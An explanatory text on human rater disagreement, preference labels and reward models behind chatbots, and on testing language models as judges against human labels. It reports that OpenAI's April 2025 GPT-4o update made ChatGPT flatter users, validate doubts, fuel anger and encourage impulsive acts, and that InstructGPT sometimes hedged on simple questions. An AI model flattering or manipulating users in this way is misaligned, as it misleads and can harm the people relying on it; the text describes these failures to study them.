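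A predicted split can also be wrong about a particular item. In the Gab data, everyone who rated the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labelled it as hate speech, but only 44% of the predicted labels were "hate", so the model's final answer was "not hate". Overall, predicted disagreement was still a useful warning that the model might be wrong. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured it by multiplying the share of predicted "hate" labels by the share of predicted "not hate" labels, which gives at most 0.25. It averaged 0.170 when the model's final answer was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. They suggest sending posts with high predicted disagreement to human moderators.

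The moderators, or the system itself, then need a rule for acting on the prediction. A platform that removes comments that more than half of people find toxic will remove one with a predicted share of 60%, but a platform that requires two-thirds will keep it. The choice depends on which mistake the platform considers worse, and the raters' labels contain no information about that.

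## Records of the preferences used to train language models

A question to a chatbot can have many acceptable answers, so developers cannot write down a single correct answer in advance. They show raters two or more answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. These preference labels usually affect the finished system indirectly, because developers use them to train a second model that rates answers in the raters' place.

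### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Raters wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs and used them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
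3. The language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from moving too far from the version produced in step 1.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise −ln P for the answers that raters chose, so r(A) − r(B) estimates the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 70% of choices favour A, the difference is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

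The difference in reward between answers A and B is 0.85 whether every rater would choose A seven times in ten, or 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B. In the first case, a chatbot that always gives A won't disappoint anyone much. In the second, it will fail the same 30% of people every time, and it might do better to ask users what kind of answer they want. The reward also leaves out how much each person cares, so a mild preference for A counts as much as a strong one for B.

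The last step of training magnifies the majority's preference. InstructGPT's penalty had a weight of 0.02, so the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.85/0.02), more than a billion billion. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it pushes a 70–30 preference towards a near-certain answer.

A single score per answer can even get the majority's preference wrong. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The formula adds the two differences in score and predicts that 84% prefer A to C. But if 40% of people rank the answers ABC, 30% rank them CAB, and 30% rank them BCA, then 60% prefer C to A.

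Asking raters to repeat a comparison can distinguish leanings from firm preferences. A rater who leans 70–30 will make the same choice twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a rater with a firm preference will always repeat it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer 58.6% of the time if they had first called it slightly better, and 73.9% if they had called it much better. Slight preferences therefore look more like leanings, although ten people are too few to be sure.

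### InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

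The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%. This agreement rate could come from an 84–16 split on every pair, or from full agreement on 45% of pairs and an even split on the rest. A separate group that OpenAI had not screened agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so choosing raters who agreed with the researchers does not seem to have made the raters agree more with each other.

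The InstructGPT training records cannot show which pairs of responses raters disagreed about, because most pairs were labelled by only one rater and the team dropped ties. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. This is nearly as accurate as using one rater's choices to predict another's.

The OpenAI team acknowledges that the labels also reflected its own preferences. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They told raters to prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also told raters to reward the model for humility about what it knew, which they suspect is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

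Developers have since become less open about their raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The companies mostly explained how raters compared answers, but gave few details about the raters' backgrounds or how they were selected and trained. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite this survey as evidence that major developers virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

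AI developers have also become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The comparison is imperfect because the index had added new criteria and companies. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that, among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two.

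Available information about other projects suggests that their raters are often unrepresentative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgements come from very small pools of raters, some of them the developer's own staff. Large pools can also be unrepresentative. In one volunteer project with over 13,000 contributors, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26.

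### An audit of HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a public collection of preference labels from Anthropic, covering helpfulness and harmlessness, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched both parts for wrong labels by comparing each pair with 15 others that had similar prompts. They audited the test pairs as follows:

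1. They measured how probable a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, found the rater's choice, first with no example and then after seeing a similar pair with its label.
2. They flagged the 450 test pairs for which the examples had the most unusual effect, in either direction.
3. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that conflicted with it most, and decided whether either label was wrong.

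Gemini marked 191 labels as wrong. It marked the flagged pair's own label as wrong in only 31.5% of the 450 cases, or about 142, so the 191 seem to include labels on some of the similar pairs. Song and colleagues then gave the same comparisons to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38.

These numbers, like those from other audits of flagged items, do not give an error rate for the whole test set. Gemini also called the label wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, which would imply nearly 1,600 wrong labels among the 8,552. But that estimate relies on one model's verdicts, and the three models often disagreed, mainly because some called labels wrong more often than others. Any two agreed on 60% to 68% of the comparisons, and all three agreed on 48%.

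What counts as "wrong" is also unclear, though some errors are easy to confirm. Song and colleagues audited HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people had scored for helpfulness, and found answers with invented citations and wrong calendar dates that had received top marks. A model noticed the wrong dates, but anyone can check them without relying on its judgement.

In HH-RLHF, some raters preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. That is an error if their task was to choose the safer answer. If the task was to say which answer they preferred, the label is an error only if the rater would withdraw it, and nobody asked the raters whether they would. When three models reject such a label, this shows only that the choice is unusual by standards the models share. The method also flags labels that conflict with those on similar pairs, and these can be sincere minority opinions as well as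 slips.

Song and colleagues offer further evidence from three other models. These disagreed with the human label on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors. Song and colleagues acknowledge that models may agree because they share assumptions. Two of the three models belong to the Qwen family, as does the model that flagged the pairs, and the third comes from Google, which also makes Gemini.

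A retraining experiment is more independent because it doesn't rely on a model to assess the test labels. After the team corrected or removed suspect labels in the training data, a newly trained model matched 68.96% of the original human test labels, compared with 68.45% for a model trained on the unchanged data. However, the improvement amounts to only about 44 pairs and comes from one training run on each version of the data.

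*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a reward model to find pairs in which the chosen answer scores lower than the rejected one. Since a reward model is itself trained on preference labels, such a conflict may mean only that two groups of raters disagreed.

### Approval without quality

Raters can report their preferences accurately and still favour worse answers, for example because a mistake is well explained. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help readers judge its answers. They used three language models as the readers and tested Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, on school maths problems at several stages of its training. When the explanation was added, readers caught 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without it if the model had only learned to imitate good answers, but 60% once it had also learned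 from preferences.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the mistake. But training also made the model more accurate, and the problems it still got wrong may have been harder to check. They also had 19 students judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives some reason to worry about persuasive errors, but does not show how often human raters reward them.

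Expectations can also affect ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use one of six language models to create an image, a job-application message and humorous acronyms. Each person first saw a page that described the model accurately or presented it as stronger or weaker than it was. People who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence higher before using it (5.46 against 4.79 on a seven-point scale), and the difference was smaller but still present afterwards. The quality of participants' work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the actual model and not on the description.

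How much people's impressions of the model changed had no significant link to the quality of their work, but it was linked to whether the model had met their expectations and to how their confidence in working with it had changed. These links are less surprising given that the same people reported their expectations, confidence and impressions in one session. Morabito and colleagues think that the problem extends to the preference data behind public rankings of models. It should matter most when users rate a product they know by name, because raters who compare two unlabelled answers cannot favour one for its model's reputation.

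OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the risk of relying too much on users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, the episode can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

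Before the release, some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. This trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had used for training. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

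### Keeping disagreement or removing noise first

The first argument for keeping disagreement in the records is that it is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, of which length was the most common. In one pair, the two answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

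Ordinary reward models largely miss disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict average helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. Its predicted scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority's choice, and by 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. A language model trained on such scores would learn to favour one answer almost as strongly in the second case as in the first.

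Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake, not only because it improves predictions. They want developers to publish each rater's labels, recruit raters as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and collect scores as well as choices. When a system must make a single decision, they suggest recording the dissenting views alongside it, as courts do. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related argument that merging preferences determines which reasonable interpretations of a prompt a model can learn from.

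Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reply that developers should first check whether the labels express preferences at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. One rater in PRISM, a collection of ratings from people around the world, scored the same exchange of greetings ("Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?") as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and keeping all three scores would not preserve a point of view.

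In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency.

The scale could explain part of this pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores for similar prompts as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, so a rater who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never be counted as inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore remove lenient ones who had real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

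In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend reducing noise by training raters, keeping tasks short and running pilot studies. Whether the remaining disagreement should be kept then depends on the task. Any disagreement over how often a name appears in a document is an error, but disagreement over whether language is sexist may reflect raters' experiences and beliefs, and the project should keep it. They also warn against using rigid definitions to force agreement. In one study of television violence, researchers who concentrated on agreement put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

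The two sides could agree on much of this, since Xu and colleagues do not want to keep misclicks and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreements are real. They differ on what to do with a dissenting label that nobody has checked. Asking raters the same questions again does not penalise a consistent minority, but it cannot detect raters who consistently apply different meanings, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

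Some reward models are designed to represent disagreement directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests models that predict both an average reward and a spread. The split on a single pair cannot determine both, because a small difference in average reward with little spread can produce the same 70–30 split as a large difference with a wide spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logical inconsistencies and models the remaining disagreement, which is about how good each answer is among raters who agree on which is better. It therefore leaves out the opposing choices that Xu and colleagues most want to keep.

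### Criteria and reasons

Developers can avoid some of these disagreements by asking a more specific question. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gives raters a written criterion for each comparison instead of asking which answer is better overall. Its raters, a small group of PhD students, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. But the team had removed 38% of the samples, including 15% because raters could not agree, so the figure does not show how much agreement the criteria alone produced.

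Written criteria are also unsuitable if the aim is to learn what people want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries compared answers according to their own opinions, not an outside standard. Choosing between a set standard and raters' own opinions is the same as choosing between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines for hate speech. InstructGPT's instructions mixed the two. They defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers but had raters settle borderline cases by asking themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

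Whichever question they ask, most projects record the rater's choice but not the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to infer the causes of disagreement from the answers. Someone who preferred the 53-word answer about necklaces may have liked its brevity, not wanted to read the longer answer or found a mistake in it. A single choice doesn't show which reason applied. If short answers win often enough, a reward model may learn to reward brevity even if raters were objecting to mistakes.

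*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a data set about how AI assistants handle personal information, is an exception. Its 599 raters marked whether each answer leaked sensitive information or omitted something necessary, chose the better answer and explained their choice in their own words. They saw an AI's comparison of the answers only after submitting their own judgement, so it could not influence their first response. The raters' explanations can show that two people chose the same answer for different reasons, but they are not a complete record of what caused the choice, because a rater persuaded by an answer's confident tone may sincerely say that it was more accurate.

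## Tests of language models as raters

A reward model learns from people's choices how to rate answers. Developers can also skip that training and give a general-purpose language model written instructions for rating answers, comments or summaries. This is cheaper and faster than using human raters, but someone has to check that the model's ratings are good enough to use.

In the usual test, several people rate a sample of items, and the developer merges their ratings into one label per item, often the median or the majority rating. The developer then measures agreement with a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha, and accepts the model if it agrees with the merged labels about as well as people agree with each other.

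Comparing a machine's agreement with a merged label to the agreement between two people favours the machine, because merging removes some of the raters' mistakes. Suppose each item has one right answer, yes or no, and people are independently right 80% of the time. Two people then agree on 68% of items. The majority of three people is right 89.6% of the time, so a machine that is right only 73% of the time matches that majority on 0.73 × 0.896 + 0.27 × 0.104, or 68% of items. The machine passes the test even though it makes about a third more mistakes than a person. A fourth person, scored in the same way as the machine, would match the majority on 74% of items.

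### Judging code with and without a fair baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much this matters in three software tasks for which earlier researchers had published both human and machine ratings. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of computer code. In the second, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers say what they changed and why. In the third, nine computer science students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. For each task, He and colleagues used the machine judge that had done best in the original study.

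They compared the machine with a held-out human rater. They removed each rater in turn, merged the others' ratings, and measured how well the removed rater agreed with the result. They also grouped items by how much the raters agreed. In the table, a summary is disputed if all three raters gave it different scores, and a commit message is disputed if its scores span at least two points. All the figures are Krippendorff's alphas.

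| Items | Number | Machine and merged label | People with each other | Held-out person and merged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, adequacy of content | 594 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| – disputed only | 23 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Python summaries, adequacy of content | 569 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| – disputed only | 68 | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Commit messages, explaining why | 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
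| – disputed only | 200 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

By the usual test, GPT-4 is better than people at judging whether a commit message explains the reason for a change (0.75 against 0.69), and Mistral Large is better at judging readability (0.28 against 0.23). Both do worse than the held-out human, though GPT-4 by only 0.03 and Mistral Large by a margin that could be due to chance. In the other seven comparisons, which cover further criteria such as conciseness and fluency, the model was clearly behind.

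Much of the language models' large apparent advantage over people on disputed items comes from how the researchers picked those items. If three raters score a summary 1, 3 and 5, it counts as disputed because their scores are far apart, so those raters are bound to agree badly with each other. The model's score played no part in the selection, and a middling score of 3 will look like good judgement.

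To test this explanation, He and colleagues treated one human rater as if that person were the model. They called a summary disputed if the other two raters disagreed about it, then compared the first rater with those two. That rater also seemed to outperform the other two, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. For commit messages, comparing GPT-4 with the held-out human had already cut its lead on disputed items to 0.06, which could be due to chance. The lead was 0.03 when three raters identified the disputed items and the other three provided the comparison. A lead of 0.07 remained when they compared GPT-4 with individual raters, without merging any labels.

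Selecting items by rater agreement can also make people look more reliable than they are. On summaries that all three raters scored identically, the held-out human has an alpha of 1 by definition, so a machine that makes even one mistake will look worse than a person. The machines' low scores on these items (GPT-4-turbo reached 0.63 and 0.68 for adequacy) show that they miss some clear cases, but an outside human rater would probably fall short of 1 too.

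Newer models did not consistently do better than the original judges. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine the verdicts of several AI agents. Each agreed with the merged labels more closely than the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. But the original judges had an advantage because they had been chosen from several models or prompts tried on the same data, while the newer models used prompts chosen for the old ones. The two multi-agent systems did well on readability, with alphas of 0.52 and 0.46, though neither was clearly better than the held-out human's 0.40.

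For developers who need a single score, He and colleagues propose one on which 0 means random rating and 1 means agreeing with individual people as well as they agree with each other. Items that people agree on get more weight. For "why", for example, the disputed half of the commit messages gets only 17% of the weight. This reduces noise, but it also lets a machine ignore minority opinions on contested items with little effect on its score.

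### Forced to choose

All these comparisons assume that a rater's answer shows how the rater understood the item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that a rater may find more than one answer reasonable and still have to pick one. They compare this forced choice with a response set, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

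Suppose 40% of raters would accept only "toxic" as a label for a comment, 40% would accept only "not toxic", and 20% would accept both. A machine judge that rates the comment many times gives these three answers in the same proportions. When forced to choose one label, people who would accept both choose "not toxic", whereas the machine chooses "toxic" in such cases. The comment is therefore rated "toxic" by 40% of people and in 60% of the machine's ratings, although the underlying judgements are the same.

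Another machine might accept only "toxic" 40% of the time, only "not toxic" 60% of the time, and never both. Its forced choices match people's perfectly, so it would score best on the usual test. But a platform might hide a comment if at least half of raters would accept "toxic" as a reasonable label. Among people, 60% would, so the platform should hide this comment. The machine with the mismatched forced choices also gives 60%, so the platform would correctly hide the comment. The machine with the matching forced choices gives 40%, so the platform would leave it up.

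Forced choices alone cannot reveal this, because many different patterns of response sets produce the same 40%. The missing quantity is the probability β that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic":

share accepting "toxic" = share choosing "toxic" + β × share choosing "not toxic"

For the people in the example, β is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. For both machines, β is zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across real models judging the fluency of summaries.

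The published experiments cover nine commercial language models and 11 tasks that involve rating properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Guerdan and colleagues used various measures of agreement to pick the best judge, then tested how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property is. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed as much as 31% worse than judges picked by comparing response sets, though in some tasks both methods picked the same judge.

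The human response sets in these experiments were partly hypothetical. The existing data sets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values for β, based on those they had measured in the models. The experiments therefore show how much harm forced choice could do if people judge two answers reasonable as often as the models did. The researchers did not measure how often people do so.

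Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations, depending on what a project can still change:

- If it can rewrite the task, it should tell raters how to settle open cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it.
- If it cannot, it should collect response sets and compare the share of people who accept each option with the machine's share, using the average squared difference.
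- If it already has forced choices, it should collect both kinds of answer for a small sample and use them to estimate β. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as having response sets for everything.
- If forced choices are all it will ever have, it should compare the full shares of each answer instead of majority labels. Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured from the people's shares to the machine's, often worked best.

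Response sets take raters more effort, and the model behind these recommendations assumes that everyone settles open cases in the same way. Asking raters which labels are reasonable also differs from asking which label is right. A rater who is sure that a comment is toxic might still mark "not toxic" as reasonable out of politeness towards people who disagree.

### How many people a machine is worth

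Resnick and colleagues, who recommend scoring classifiers against one rater at a time, also offer an alternative to a pass mark. Their measure, rater equivalence, is the number of human raters whose combined labels score as well as the machine. A project can calculate it as follows:

1. Set one rater's labels aside as the target.
2. Combine the labels of k other raters and score the result against the target.
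3. Repeat this with different targets and different groups, and average the scores for each value of k.
4. Score the machine against the same targets, and find the k at which people do equally well.

Suppose raters are independently right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. One rater then matches another on 58% of items, the majority vote of three raters matches another rater on 61%, and the majority vote of five does so on 63%. A machine that matches a rater on 61% of items has a rater equivalence of three. Wulczyn and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between their model and pooled crowd workers.

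This avoids the uneven comparison, because the machine and the panel face the same targets. A project can also use the result to decide whom to hire. If the machine predicts other raters' answers as well as a panel of three, it predicts them better than the two raters the project was going to hire. But a machine that equals three crowd workers may not equal one specialist. The measure also gives a machine a higher score for sharing the raters' mistakes. In the example, a machine that is always right would match a single rater on only 70% of items, while one that had learned the raters' common errors could match on more.

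### Correcting the machine with a small human sample

A machine judge can be useful even if it makes systematic mistakes, provided that people measure them. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for averages and similar statistics. The machine labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the two on the sample corrects the machine's overall figure:

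corrected share = machine's share overall + (people's share in the sample − machine's share in the sample)

Suppose a machine labels 10,000 comments and marks 30% of them as toxic. People and the machine both label another 400 comments, drawn at random from the same source. The machine marks 124 of the 400 as toxic (31%), and people mark 96 (24%). The corrected estimate of the toxic share is 30% + (24% − 31%) = 23%.

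The machine's figure is about 7 percentage points too high, so its 95% margin of sampling error of only 0.9 points gives false confidence. The human sample alone gives 24%, with a margin of 4.2 points. The margin of the corrected estimate depends on how often people and the machine disagree about individual comments. If the machine flagged 40 comments in the sample that people did not, and missed 12 that people flagged, the margin is 3.6 points. People would have had to label about 550 comments to get that margin without the machine.

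That is a modest saving. With the same correction, a machine that disagreed with people on more than about 18% of comments would make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. Later versions of the method address this by giving the machine's labels less weight. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

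The correction moves the estimate towards people's labels, so any flaws in those labels affect the result. Guerdan and colleagues warn that the method usually treats one forced-choice answer per item as correct. In their example of the open cases, it would "correct" a machine's ratings even if the machine had interpreted every comment as people do.

### Choosing between research proposals

Most adults can try to judge whether a comment is toxic. Developers also want models to judge work that only specialists understand, and specialists may disagree as much as anyone. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

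Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research problem. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They scored alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test included a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored both with strong confidence and at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and that researcher's preference counted as the right answer for each.

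The filter was necessary because the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Before the discussions, they preferred the same proposal as researchers from the other discussion pair 53% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 49%, so discussion alone did not bring the two sides closer. Agreement rose only among judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the finished test's labels 77% of the time. This estimate is based on 85 pairs and excludes seven ties. Counting the ties as coin tosses lowers it to 75%.

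Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, matching the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. The lowest score was about 41%. The top score is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed, there would still have been roughly a 40% chance of the best one scoring that high. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence that its result was not luck. All the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. The lowest score need not mean that a model prefers what researchers reject, since about one in 19 models would score 41% or less by guessing.

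A low score could mean that the models judge badly or that the labels are poor. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and researchers identify it independently and equally often. If they agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match the labels on about 87% of pairs, and a model that matches on 60% would be right on about 64%. Under these assumptions, the model is much worse than the researchers.

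If Fable 5 were a perfect judge, the labels would be wrong 40% of the time. Researchers who made that many mistakes independently would agree on only 52% of pairs, but these agreed on 77%, so they would have to share many of their mistakes. That is possible, since all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme or one research centre, but it would require a large common bias.

The assumption that one proposal is always better is less secure. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced some disagreements to mistakes, with 17% coming from a researcher misreading the proposal and 9% from one not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work more widely, which future experiments might settle. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, where both researchers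 could be right by their own standards. To the extent that the labels reflect such priorities, a low score means only that a model does not share the priorities of ten people.

Some of the models' faults can be detected without human labels. When the researchers swapped the order of two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score worst. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that machine judges give inconsistent scores when they rate the same thing repeatedly. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that answered the same prompt, but there were only 18 such pairs.

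Conditions were not ideal for the human raters either. *TASTE* gave researchers six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong also calculated a total of about ten minutes, and thought that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Researchers who spent a day on each proposal might agree with one another more, and might choose different labels.

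### When the machine is better than the labels

If a question has a right answer, human labels are a sound standard only while the machine is more likely than the label to be wrong when the two disagree. Suppose labels are right 87% of the time and the machine makes its mistakes independently. If the machine is right 80% of the time, it is wrong in about 63% of the disagreements. At 87%, the machine and the label are equally likely to be wrong. At 95%, the label is wrong in about 74% of the disagreements, and correcting the machine to match the labels will make it worse.

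Labels can still help rank machines beyond that point, but the measured differences between machines are smaller. A machine that improves from 90% to 100% accuracy gains about 7 points when scored against labels that are right 87% of the time, but only 2 points against labels that are right 60% of the time. A test with 92 pairs is far too small to detect a 2-point difference. The ranking can also be wrong if the machines share some of the raters' mistakes.

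A project needs evidence beyond its labels to judge how accurate the labels or the model are. It can have better-informed people review a random sample of the items on which the two disagree, without telling them which answers came from the model. If the reviewers side with the model at least half the time, the original labels are no longer good enough to correct it.

Eventually the reviewers may also know less than the machine, and then only evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion will help. For research proposals, running the experiments can provide that evidence, and Baig and colleagues cite earlier work that measures research taste by such results. But they point out that some safety research concerns the risks of future AI systems, which nobody can yet observe.

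For questions about people's own attitudes, however, those people's considered answers are the standard, no matter how capable the language model is. If a platform wants to know what share of its users find "Well done, genius" offensive, a model may predict their answers better than any single rater can. But if it predicts 30% and a careful survey of all the users finds 60%, the model is wrong.
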